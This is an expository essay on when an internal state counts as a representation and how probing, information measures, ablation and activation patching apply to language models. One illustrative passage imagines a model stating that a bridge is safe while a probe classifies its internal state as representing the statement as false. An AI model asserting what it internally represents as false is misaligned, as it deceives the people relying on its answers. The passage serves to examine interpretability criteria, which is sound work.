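# When an internal state counts as a representation, and how the criteria apply to language models

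## Internal states, representations and language models

A representation stands for something. A road map stands for a city's streets, and many neuroscientists hold that certain patterns of activity in a rat's brain stand for places in a maze. Researchers now report that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, represent things like the grammar of a sentence, the layout of a game board or the truth of a statement. Whether they are right depends partly on what happens inside the models and partly on what "represents" means, which philosophers and scientists disagree about. Some define representation only by causes and functions. On their view, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, if later processing uses that information, and perhaps if the state can be wrong. Others reserve the word for states that play a role in thought, by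 calling up further states or by being used in inference, report and deliberation.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, uses "internal state" for anything measurable inside a system, whether or not it turns out to be a representation. In a language model the internal states are numbers, and most arguments about whether they are representations depend on where those numbers come from and what happens to them next.

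### From tokens to activations

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Tokens are words or parts of words. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words, but German words break into more tokens. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. In their example of prediction, a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 44% to "all" and 33% to "the".

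Most language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a table learned in training. At this stage the vector for "it" is the same in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more, and each layer changes them in two steps.

Attention comes first and moves information between token positions. The model computes a "query" from the vector at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector at that position and each earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key to score how well they match, scales the scores, and converts them into weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. Several of these operations, called attention heads, run in parallel. One head may match verbs with their subjects, while another may link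 pronouns to what they refer to. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes the vector at each position separately.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, illustrate the effect with the words "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The sentence could continue with "was too tired" or "was too wide", and the model processes "it" before either ending appears. The vector at that position might therefore draw on both "chicken" and "road".

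Neither step overwrites the vector. Each one adds its output to what is already there:

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *f*ₗ

Here *h*ₗ is the vector at one token position after layer *l*, *a*ₗ is what attention adds in that layer, and *f*ₗ is what the feed-forward network adds. This running sum is called the residual stream, a picture that Jurafsky and Martin take from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At any depth, the stream equals the starting vector plus everything that the components below have added. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes that the stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Anything one layer computes that a later layer relies on has to travel through the stream, which is why so much of the search for representations takes place there.

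A network's activations at a given layer and token position are the numbers it computes there while processing an input. Its weights, by contrast, stay fixed once training ends. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so it has about 131,000 activations per token even counting only the state of the stream after each layer.

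After the top layer, the model converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. If it picks "all" in the example above, the next prediction gives "the" a probability of 77%. This loop matters for anything one might call a model's reasoning, because attention in a given layer draws only on what the layers below have computed, at the current position and earlier ones. A result that first appears in the top layer can therefore reach the lower layers at later positions only through the written token, which carries much less information than a vector of 4,096 numbers.

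Researchers use probes and interventions to connect a model's activations with features of the text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a feature from the activations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate probing with grammatical number. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", not "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers collect activations from many sentences with subjects labelled singular or plural, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about number, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test for use with an intervention, in which they change an activation or a piece of text during processing and observe what changes downstream. Millière and Buckner cite Lasri and colleagues (2022), who erased information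 about number from a model's activations and found that the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. In a paper map of Toronto, the vehicle is the inked paper and the content is the layout of the streets. In a thermometer, the vehicle is the height of a column of liquid and the content is the temperature. The vehicle need not resemble the content. A flat map can show a hilly city, and a pattern of activation can represent the subject of a sentence as plural without being plural itself.

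The distinction also lets researchers discuss a vehicle before they have decided what its content is. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, defines vehicles as potential carriers of content so that researchers can locate a vehicle and study its effects without assuming that it has any content. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes inserting an activation pattern derived from Qwen2 into Phi-3. Phi-3's output shifted measurably toward the region associated with the original input, compared with a control, but when Phi-3 generated text freely, its content diverged from the source. The paper therefore claims only the transfer of a vehicle. This result covers one pair of models, but it gives a reason not to infer that content is the same from a pattern's causal effects alone.

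### Three questions that often run together

The claim that a model represents something raises three questions: whether the state is a representation at all, what it represents, and whether it belongs to the whole system or only to one of its parts. Martínez calls the first two the status question and the content question. Many theorists treat these two as fairly independent, though some, including the philosopher Nicholas Shea, think they must be answered together.

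We can have good reason to call an internal state a representation without knowing exactly what it represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain, the optic tectum, responds to small dark moving spots and that this activity drives the frog's prey-catching response. There is a good case that the activity is a representation, since it carries information and the frog's behavior depends on it. But as Baker and colleagues note, researchers still debate whether its content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving object", and the causal evidence does not decide between them.

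To decide whose representation an internal state is, Baker and colleagues suggest starting from a task and identifying the state's user as whatever uses it to perform that task. In a frog, for example, the user is the whole animal if the task is catching a fly, but a circuit inside the animal if the task is steering a movement toward a spot. Both descriptions can be correct, and neither implies that the frog has a thought about flies.

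The user of a state can also be outside the system. A forester can tell a tree's age from the rings in its stump, but, as Martínez points out, nothing in the tree reads them. A researcher using a probe can be in the same position, because the classifier reads the activations and perhaps nothing in the model does. Even when an intervention shows that later layers rely on the state, those layers may be its only users. A model might use a signal for grammatical number to choose between "is" and "are" without being able to report that the subject was plural. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) treats subpersonal states, which belong to a part of a system and not to the person or agent, as the standard case of representation, so this limitation would not rule out calling the signal a representation.

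### Loose and strict uses of the word

Machine learning researchers rarely ask whether an internal state counts as a representation, because they ordinarily use the word so broadly that the answer is yes. Millière and Buckner observe that practitioners often apply "representation" to any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input or mediates between layers. By that standard, every layer of every working network is full of representations. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey, who calls the resulting theory "utterly vacuous" because the word no longer explains anything if every causal step between input and output counts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes a similar point with the bimetallic strip, a piece of metal that bends as the temperature changes. One can describe the bend as a representation of temperature, but the description adds little unless some system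 uses the strip as a stand-in for temperature.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept the loose usage as engineering shorthand but object when people use evidence for representation in the loose sense to support a conclusion that needs the strict one. Their example is the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), who compared models by checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one model also do so in another. The match improved as models grew larger and more capable, even between models with different designs and models of different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues proposed that the models are converging because there is one underlying reality to converge on.

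Landau and Keren reply that a match in structure does not settle what either model's states are about. Two models could organize their inputs similarly because both have learned the same useful regularities, whatever those regularities stand for. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that chance correlations become more common as models grow, and that correcting for this removes many of the reported matches, although more local ones remain. The correction weakens the evidence for convergence, but Landau and Keren's own objection would apply even if every match had remained.

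Baker and colleagues sort existing uses of "representation" into three levels, according to whether a state carries information, carries it in a usable form, or carries information that is actually used. They regard no level as more correct than another, but ask researchers to say which one they mean.

### The criteria, and what depends on them

Five criteria cover most of the disagreement:

- Information: a state represents a feature only if it reliably varies with that feature.
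- Use: a state represents a feature only if the system's later processing relies on the information the state carries.
- Error: a state represents a feature only if it could be wrong about it.
- Evocation: a state represents something only if it brings about further states concerning that thing.
- Deliberation: a state represents something only if it is available to the system's reasoning and report.

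Evocation and deliberation are mentalistic criteria because they tie representation to a role in thought. A theorist can adopt several of the five criteria together. According to Millière and Buckner, theories that try to explain content in natural-scientific terms have converged on information and use, and the capacity for error separates a representation from a mere effect.

A state must meet every criterion above to count as a representation. Yetman instead gives four conditions, which elaborate on information and use, and claims that a state meeting all four is a representation. He leaves open whether a state that misses one might still qualify. Failing one of his conditions is therefore weaker evidence that a state is not a representation than failing one of the criteria above.

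The choice of criterion affects what one can say about a model. Suppose a model writes that a certain bridge is safe, while a probe on its activations classifies the statement as false. If a representation only has to carry information, the probe result is enough to say that the model represents the statement as false. If the state must also be used, there has to be evidence that intervening on it changes what the model does. The error criterion further requires a reason to think that the state is supposed to track truth rather than, say, how unusual the sentence is. Even then, the state fails the deliberation criterion if it cannot affect the model's reasoning or reports. A newspaper could run the headline "AI knew the bridge was unsafe" based on the probe alone, and readers would understand "knew" in something like the deliberative sense.

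"Knew" and "believed" may also require more than representation does. Baker and colleagues think a system could plausibly have representations at all three of their levels and still lack beliefs, understanding or a mind. According to Millière and Buckner, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) find strong evidence that language models have representations but consider it debatable whether these amount to beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt. Cappelen and Dever (2025) think the internal evidence is unnecessary because people who can reliably tell that a model has answered a question are entitled to credit it with the beliefs that answering involves. By contrast, Millière and Buckner cite Krakauer (2025) for the view that genuine representation occurs only in conscious, deliberate processes such as planning and imagination. On that view, the probe on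 the bridge statement has not found a representation, and further experiments on the same activations would not change that.

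## Carrying information about something

On the most permissive of the five criteria, a state represents a feature if it reliably varies with that feature. A successful probe for grammatical number is enough to show that a model's activations meet this criterion, whether or not any later layer uses them.

### Measuring information in bits

The usual measure is mutual information, which comes from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. It is the amount by which learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a feature *Z* and an activation *A*,

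*I*(*Z*; *A*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *A*)

*H*(*Z*), the entropy of the feature, is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the activation. *H*(*Z* | *A*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If each value *z* occurs with probability *p*(*z*), then *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*), in bits.

Suppose that singular and plural subjects are equally common, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, and that a probe correctly predicts whether the subject is singular or plural 95% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. The uncertainty remaining after the prediction is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits, so the prediction carries about 0.71 bits. Since the probe computed it from the activation alone, the activation must carry at least that much, and a better probe might show that it carries more. A probe that is right 75% of the time, again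 with symmetric errors, yields only 0.19 bits, so accuracy can be a misleading guide to the amount of information.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes training a probe as a way to estimate mutual information. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this idea into a test, under which activations carry information about a property if researchers can train a probe whose average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, stays below some threshold on inputs it has not seen. The test uses new inputs because a coincidental correlation would not carry over to them.

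Harding also points out that a single activation has no mutual information with anything, because it is a constant and learning a constant reduces no uncertainty. The statement "this activation carries the information that the subject is plural" is shorthand for a claim about how activations vary across many sentences, together with some way of decoding them.

### Information, usable information and used information

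The three levels that Baker and colleagues distinguish start from this criterion:

- Information: a state represents whatever it statistically depends on, provided the dependence is not spurious.
- Usable information: the information must also bear on the system's goals, or come in a format that the system could plausibly read, or both.
- Used information: the state must actually affect what happens downstream.

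A person's heart rate represents their excitement in the sense of carrying information about it, since it varies with how excited they are. Any other symptom of excitement represents it in the same sense.

At the level of usable information, the information must be both easy to decode and useful for the task at hand, and it can meet one requirement without the other. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, which people need all the time, but no simple decoder could read it until the visual system has processed the signals a good deal. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in a format that is easy to read, but the texture would be useless for finding the way to the food. It would become useful if the rat started looking for a place to climb out.

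Baker and colleagues rank no level above the others because researchers need different things from the concept. An engineer who wants to control a robotic arm from brain activity needs information in a decodable format, whether or not the brain uses it. Someone explaining why an animal turned left needs to know which states made a difference to the turn. The levels also aren't simply stricter versions of one another. Activity in a mouse's brain can trace an imagined route through a maze that the mouse has never run. This activity can count as usable because it could help with a future task, but it need not carry information about the animal's present surroundings. Actual use is not always the better standard. A person who has memorized a foreign phrase by sound may not use it until they learn the language, and researchers studying how they learn would miss the phrase if they counted only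 states already in use.

In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they thought at and which they published at. Some published at a lower level than they thought at, and nobody did the reverse. This mismatch is a reason to check which level a paper's evidence supports.

### Why information is too cheap

Tolerance about research tools does not make every claim of representation informative. At the level of information, effects represent their causes and causes represent their effects, so green leaves represent past sunlight. The trouble is worse in a neural network, because of a theorem known as the data-processing inequality. For any function *f*,

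*I*(*Z*; *f*(*X*)) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *X*)

Computing something from *X* cannot add information about *Z*. A language model computes its activations from the text, so no layer can carry more information about whether the subject is singular or plural than the text does.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved that BERT, an early transformer, does not lose any of this information either. They assumed that BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two different words in context. This is a mild assumption if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic, since vectors have so many possible values. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence from the vectors. The inequality therefore applies in both directions, and the vectors carry exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

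The same argument applies beyond syntax. A decoder with a built-in encyclopedia could work out whether many sentences are true from their letters alone, or from any activations that preserve the letters. Its success would not be evidence that the model had worked out anything. Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) argue more generally that a sufficiently expressive probe, given enough training data, can learn any task from an encoding that loses no information about the input.

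Pimentel and colleagues argued that if the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest lower bound. But they doubted whether this would reveal anything about the model, and urged researchers to study instead how easily information can be extracted.

Their own experiment shows why ease of extraction matters. They compared how much information about parts of speech multilingual BERT and fastText carry in eleven languages. FastText gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT must carry at least as much information as fastText, because the word can be recovered from its BERT vector. But the estimates for BERT were higher in only five languages, and equal or slightly lower in the other six. The researchers attribute the lower estimates to the difficulty of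 training good probes on limited data.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar gap. An enemy's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are worthless to someone who cannot break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set *V* of decoders that an observer is able to use:

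*I*ᵥ(*A* → *Z*) = *H*ᵥ(*Z*) − *H*ᵥ(*Z* | *A*)

Here *H*ᵥ(*Z* | *A*) is the lowest average loss that any decoder in *V* can reach when it predicts *Z* from *A*, and *H*ᵥ(*Z*) is the lowest any can reach without seeing *A*. If *V* contains every possible decoder, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If *V* is limited, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so decrypting a message can create usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a state that encodes a feature in a highly nonlinear form may carry a lot of total information about it but little usable information.

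Under this definition, the layers of a network can increase usable information by reformatting their input, whereas they can at best preserve mutual information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned from the rules and its own play, without human data. Classical measures imply that it gained almost no information in becoming superhuman, because the rules and the learning algorithm are both short to describe. Finzi and colleagues reasonably take this as a fault in the measures, and make information depend on the observer's computing power. The same object can then carry different amounts of information for different observers, so a claim about what a state carries is incomplete unless it specifies the decoder.

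### Linear probes

The most common choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and makes its prediction from the total. It has little power to solve a task by itself, so its success is due in large part to the format of the activations.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports such a test on 25 models, using linear probes to detect whether a sentence is grammatical. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of 67 datasets from BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical contrasts, for the tiny Pythia-14m and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. If the proof about BERT carries over, both models preserve nearly everything in the text that bears on grammar. They would then differ in format, with grammaticality much easier to read from the larger model's internal states.

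A linear probe can also miss information that a state carries. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that the information is not available in linear form.

A linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a world described by two numbers, scrambled them with a fixed random function and passed the result through a small network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover the two numbers almost perfectly, even if the network's weights were random. This happens because a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any smooth quantity.

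Kutluozen and colleagues then reversed the test and measured how much of the variation in the activations could be predicted from the two numbers. It was about 20% for the random network and 99% for a network trained to recover the numbers under a penalty on large weights. Six pretrained vision models fell between a random network and one organized mainly around the features in question. The experiments did not cover language models, and a width of 100 is not a useful guide for tasks with more than two quantities to recover. The probe's result is still evidence of usable information, since the numbers were linearly available in the random network. But the experiments undermine the inference from "a linear probe can read this feature" to "the model has learned to organize its activations around this feature".

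### Control tasks and other limits

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself rather than the model it reads. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from before the transformer became standard. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have encoded these assignments, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing them.

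A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real part-of-speech task and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's high score on real parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network did nearly as well on tags that ELMo had never learned. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

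Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing, although memory is a large part of knowing a language. The penalty makes sense on Harding's reading, in which researchers use probes as stand-ins for the model's later layers. If those layers do not detect a property by memorizing a list of words, a probe that does so is a poor stand-in. This answers the objection only if the later layers do not rely on such memorization, which the control task does not test.

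Researchers now adapt the controls to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls. The average margin was about 0.28 with LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination.

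A good control rules out one shortcut, but a probe that reads a property closely correlated with the target would also do better on the real labels than on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore claims too much when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

There are other ways to limit a decoder. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the data it may learn from, so that information counts for more if the decoder can learn to extract it from few examples. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) accepts nonlinear probes but requires the family of allowed probes to stay the same under affine changes of coordinates, such as rotating, stretching or shifting the activation space. Methods that go beyond probing also need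 some limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that arbitrarily complex maps can align nearly any network with any algorithm.

### Whose limits should set the decoder's?

A probe meant to show what information the model could use should have the same abilities as the part of the model that reads the state. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2022) proposes building the probe as a copy of that part's architecture. A linear probe is right for the last layer of a typical language model, where the model applies a linear map before turning the result into probabilities, but it may be wrong for other layers.

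They applied the principle to attention heads. They built a probe with the same form as a head and trained its weights from scratch to recover a sentence's syntax tree, a record of which word depends on which. They estimated that an average English sentence carries 31.2 bits about its tree. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from the best layer of BERT, whereas a more constrained probe of a kind common in earlier work extracted at most 23. An untrained network of the same design gave no comparable result, so training had made the syntax easier to extract. Yet none of BERT's own heads computed attention weights that closely resembled a syntax tree. The heads could read the syntax, and several may each read part of it, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do.

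A criterion that refers to a reader must also specify what the reader is. An activation in a middle layer feeds the attention heads of the next layer, but it also feeds all the layers above, which together can compute far more than a single head. If the reader is the whole rest of the network, then the vectors entering the bottom layer already carry usable information about everything the model later computes, and the criterion is nearly as easy to satisfy as before. Baker and colleagues accept a similar conclusion about the eye. A person's visual system can decode object identity from the retina, so one could say that the retina represents objects for that person, though not for an eavesdropper with less computing power. Similarly, an encrypted file could represent its contents only for those who hold the key.

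A single component is usually better for locating where a model makes a feature explicit, because its results differ between layers. But researchers choose it because of the question they are asking. Harding treats the full set of acceptable stand-ins for the later layers as an open problem, and Baker and colleagues concede that the level of usable information cannot settle disputes about which decoder or task is right.

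### Correlated contents and mistakes

Even a perfectly chosen decoder would not settle what a state represents. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Their activity correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with an element of a texture, and judged by information alone, it represents all of these. The same problem arises along the causal chain from an object to the brain. As Landau and Keren explain, a brain state that varies with the presence of a dog also varies with the light the dog reflects and with the image on the retina, and covariance gives no reason to count the dog, rather than the light or the image, as what the state represents.

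Researchers can separate some of these candidates by choosing inputs in which they differ. In "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is plural but the nearest noun is singular, so testing a probe on such sentences can show which noun's number the activations track more closely. This works only if the properties differ in some available input and someone has thought to test them. Where researchers cannot separate two properties, Harding allows that it may be genuinely indeterminate which one the activations represent.

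Mutual information also doesn't measure whether a state is correct. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the person reaches to the left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is. But their internal states vary with the object's position as reliably as anyone else's, so they carry as much information about it. Similarly, a number probe that was wrong 95% of the time, with symmetric errors, would also yield 0.71 bits, because one could reverse its guesses.

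The original probe's failure on 5% of sentences also does not show that the model is wrong about 5% of subjects. The probe may have drawn its boundary in the wrong place, the activations may track the nearest noun instead of the subject, or the model may have misread the sentence. The calculation gives 0.71 bits whichever of these is true.

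## Being used by the system

A probe can recover whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural from activations that have no effect on the verb the model writes. The use criterion rules out such cases because it requires later processing to rely on the information.

### What relying on information means

Harding defines use relative to a task. A pattern of activations meets the criterion if the model uses the information the pattern carries about a property to perform that task. The test is whether the model would do worse at the task, in the way one would expect, if someone changed an activation so that it carried less information about the property but was otherwise the same.

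Probes again stand in for the later layers. An intervention *a* on an activation *h* reduces the information about a property if, for every successful probe *g* that is a plausible stand-in,

*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*))

Here *H* is the entropy of the probe's prediction, so the probe must become less certain, while probes for all other properties must give almost the same predictions as before. If erasing grammatical number from "The man with the children" also scrambled the information about which word depends on which, the model might choose the wrong verb, but we could not tell from the error which loss caused it.

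The requirement that performance falls "in an expected way" excludes another kind of false positive. A model that gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% should move towards even odds once it loses the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If it instead gave "was" 99%, its performance might drop, but "was" is also singular, so the change would not be evidence that the model had lost that information.

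No experiment can check every probe and every other property. Harding therefore treats the definition as an ideal that experiments approximate, for instance by training several probes and comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size.

Yetman requires a representation to carry information, and he adds three conditions on how the system uses it. First, the system must be able to adjust its behavior to the state in a way that fits the state's content. Someone who could only use a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk would not be exploiting its information about streets. Second, exploiting the information must enable robust behavior related to the feature the information is about, meaning behavior that survives small changes in circumstances. Third, the state must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behavior. A map of Toronto carries information about the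 ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody's navigation has anything to do with ink supplies, so the map does not represent them.

Yetman objects to tying representation to one task. A map of Toronto helps to explain how a driver gets from any point in the city to any other, and a definition that covers one trip at a time misses this generality. But his own notion of robustness has no fixed threshold. He discusses a finding that BERT, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, relied on a shortcut that treated a sentence as entailing anything built from its own words. The shortcut works on common test sets but fails on sets designed to expose it. Yetman accepts that whether such behavior is robust depends on the task and environment, so applying his account also requires specifying a range of tasks, though a wider one than Harding's. The two also disagree about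 whether a representation must be capable of misrepresenting.

### Erasing grammatical number

Researchers mainly rely on two interventions to test whether a model uses an internal state. Ablation removes an activation or some of the information in it. Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded while the model processed a different input.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used ablation on BERT, which fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text. They hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and compared the probabilities BERT gave to its singular and plural forms. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go".

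They first used linear probes to look for information about grammatical number. At the nouns, the probes removed nearly all uncertainty about number in every layer. At the hidden verb, the probes found no information about number at the bottom of the network, where the same placeholder vector stands in for every hidden word. The information grew from layer to layer and was nearly complete by the middle of the network.

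They then erased it. If *θ* is the vector of a linear probe's weights, one can remove whatever the probe reads by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along *θ*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*θ* · *h* / *θ* · *θ*) *θ*

For example, if *θ* is (1, 1) and *h* is (3, 1), then *θ* · *h* is 4 and *θ* · *θ* is 2. Subtracting (4/2) × *θ* from *h* leaves (1, −1), whose dot product with *θ* is zero. Number might still be recoverable along a different direction, so Lasri and colleagues trained a new probe on what remained, erased its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover number.

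Finally, they checked BERT's verbs. Accuracy fell most where the erasure had also removed number from later layers. Erasing number at the noun's position lowered accuracy only up to layer 8 of 12, and erasing it at the verb's position lowered accuracy only after layer 9, so the information had evidently moved from the noun's position to the verb's by then. Accuracy dropped by about 10% when the researchers stopped the verb's position from attending directly to the noun, and by up to about 40% when they stopped every position from doing so. Much of the information must therefore have traveled through other words.

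Different directions carry grammatical number at nouns and at verbs. The erasure is unlikely to have simply damaged BERT, because erasing the verb directions at the noun, or the noun directions at the verb, did no harm. A probe's direction can therefore matter for one kind of word and be irrelevant for another.

Harding points out that this method may erase too little or too much. It erases only what linear probes can read, so nonlinear probes can sometimes still recover the property. It may also erase other properties, because the directions that carry them can overlap with those that carry number. Comparing nouns with verbs reduces this worry but does not remove it, since the noun directions could also carry other information about nouns that BERT needs.

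Patching doesn't require finding a direction first. A researcher could record the activation at "boys" in one sentence, insert it at "boy" in another, and see whether the model's prediction changes from "goes" to "go". This works best if the two sentences differ only in number, and such pairs are hard to construct for most properties outside simple grammar. Harding adds that patching assumes the model processed the first sentence correctly. If it treated "boys" as singular, the patch would copy that error into the second sentence.

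### Two toy networks

Even a clean intervention can mislead. Suppose a network has two units, *u*₁ and *u*₂, which both equal +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The network computes a total and outputs "are" if the total is positive, "is" if it is negative, and either at random if it is zero. In a "one-wire" network, the total is *u*₁. In a "two-wire" network, it is *u*₁ + *u*₂. A probe can read the subject's number perfectly from either unit in both networks.

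The table gives the results for a plural subject. Ablating a unit sets it to 0, and patching sets it to −1, its value in a singular sentence.

| Intervention | One-wire total | One-wire verb | Two-wire total | Two-wire verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | are | 2 | are |
| Ablate *u*₁ | 0 | random | 1 | are |
| Ablate *u*₂ | 1 | are | 1 | are |
| Ablate both | 0 | random | 0 | random |
| Patch *u*₁ | −1 | is | 0 | random |
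| Patch *u*₂ | 1 | are | 0 | random |

In the one-wire network, *u*₂ carries as much information as *u*₁, but nothing depends on *u*₂. Ablating each unit separately reveals this, while erasing a probe's direction may not. Because the two units always agree, a probe trained on both may weight them equally. Erasing its direction, (1, 1), sets both units to 0 and makes the verb random. This shows that something along that direction affects the verb, but not that both units do.

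In the two-wire network, the total depends on both units, yet ablating either one leaves the verb unchanged. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at once, either of which would have been enough. An ablation that doesn't change the output is therefore weak evidence that a state is unused. Patching is a better test here, because the wrong value in one unit cancels the right value in the other. Measuring the total instead of the verb would also help, since ablating one unit lowers the total from 2 to 1.

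If one applies Harding's definition to each unit of the two-wire network separately and measures performance by the choice of verb, both *u*₁ and *u*₂ count as unused, because ablating either one removes all the information in that unit without making the verb choice worse. The definition gives the right answer when applied to the pair. A probe can still read number from the pair if either unit is intact, so removing the information means changing both. But it is hard to know which units to group together, because a set of *n* units has 2*ⁿ* subsets, which is too many to test in a layer with thousands of units.

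Harding acknowledges that back-up mechanisms can hide an intervention's effect, and suggests measuring how the intervention changes the prediction that can be read from each later layer, not only the final output. Interventions can also push activations outside their normal range. In ordinary use, neither unit in the toy networks ever equals 0 and the two never disagree, so both ablation and patching put the network in a state it would not otherwise enter. A real network's behavior in such a state may reveal little about how it normally works.

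### A representation or a link in a chain?

The philosopher Ramsey argued in 2007 that a state is not necessarily a representation even if interventions show that it carries information the system uses. Under what he called the job description challenge, anyone who calls a state a representation must explain what it does, beyond passing an effect along, that makes it function as one.

A gun's firing pin shows why the challenge is hard to meet. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, so its movement carries information about the trigger. The gun's firing depends on that movement, and the gun won't fire if the pin is removed. But we can explain the gun completely by describing how one part pushes the next, and saying that the pin represents the trigger adds nothing. The signal for grammatical number in BERT might also be just a link in a causal chain.

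Yetman appeals to robustness. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many starting points and around many obstacles. A purely physical account of its behavior would need a different explanation for each route, whereas one that refers to the squirrel's representations of the goal and the space covers them all. This gives a reason to speak of representations when doing so explains many cases together. Robustness is less helpful with simple signals, since a well-made gun is also robust in a sense.

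Another answer appeals to structure. On this view, which Shea and others have developed, a set of internal states represents a set of things because relations among the states mirror relations among the things, and the system exploits the match. More exactly, there is a way *f* of assigning states to things such that, for any states *a* and *b*,

*R*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*))

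where *R* is a relation inside the system and *S* is a relation outside it. In a rat's hippocampus, each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighboring places tend to excite each other, so the strength of the connections mirrors nearness in space. Several models of route planning propose that the rat's brain runs this network "offline" to find the shortest way to a goal. If they are right, the cells do something that a firing pin does not: the plan works because the pattern of connections matches the layout of the maze.

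A structural correspondence alone shows very little. One can assign any 64 units at random to the 64 squares of a game board and define *R* to hold between two units whenever their squares are adjacent. The resulting correspondence is perfect but explains nothing. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) draws on Shea to set two tests for whether a system exploits a correspondence.

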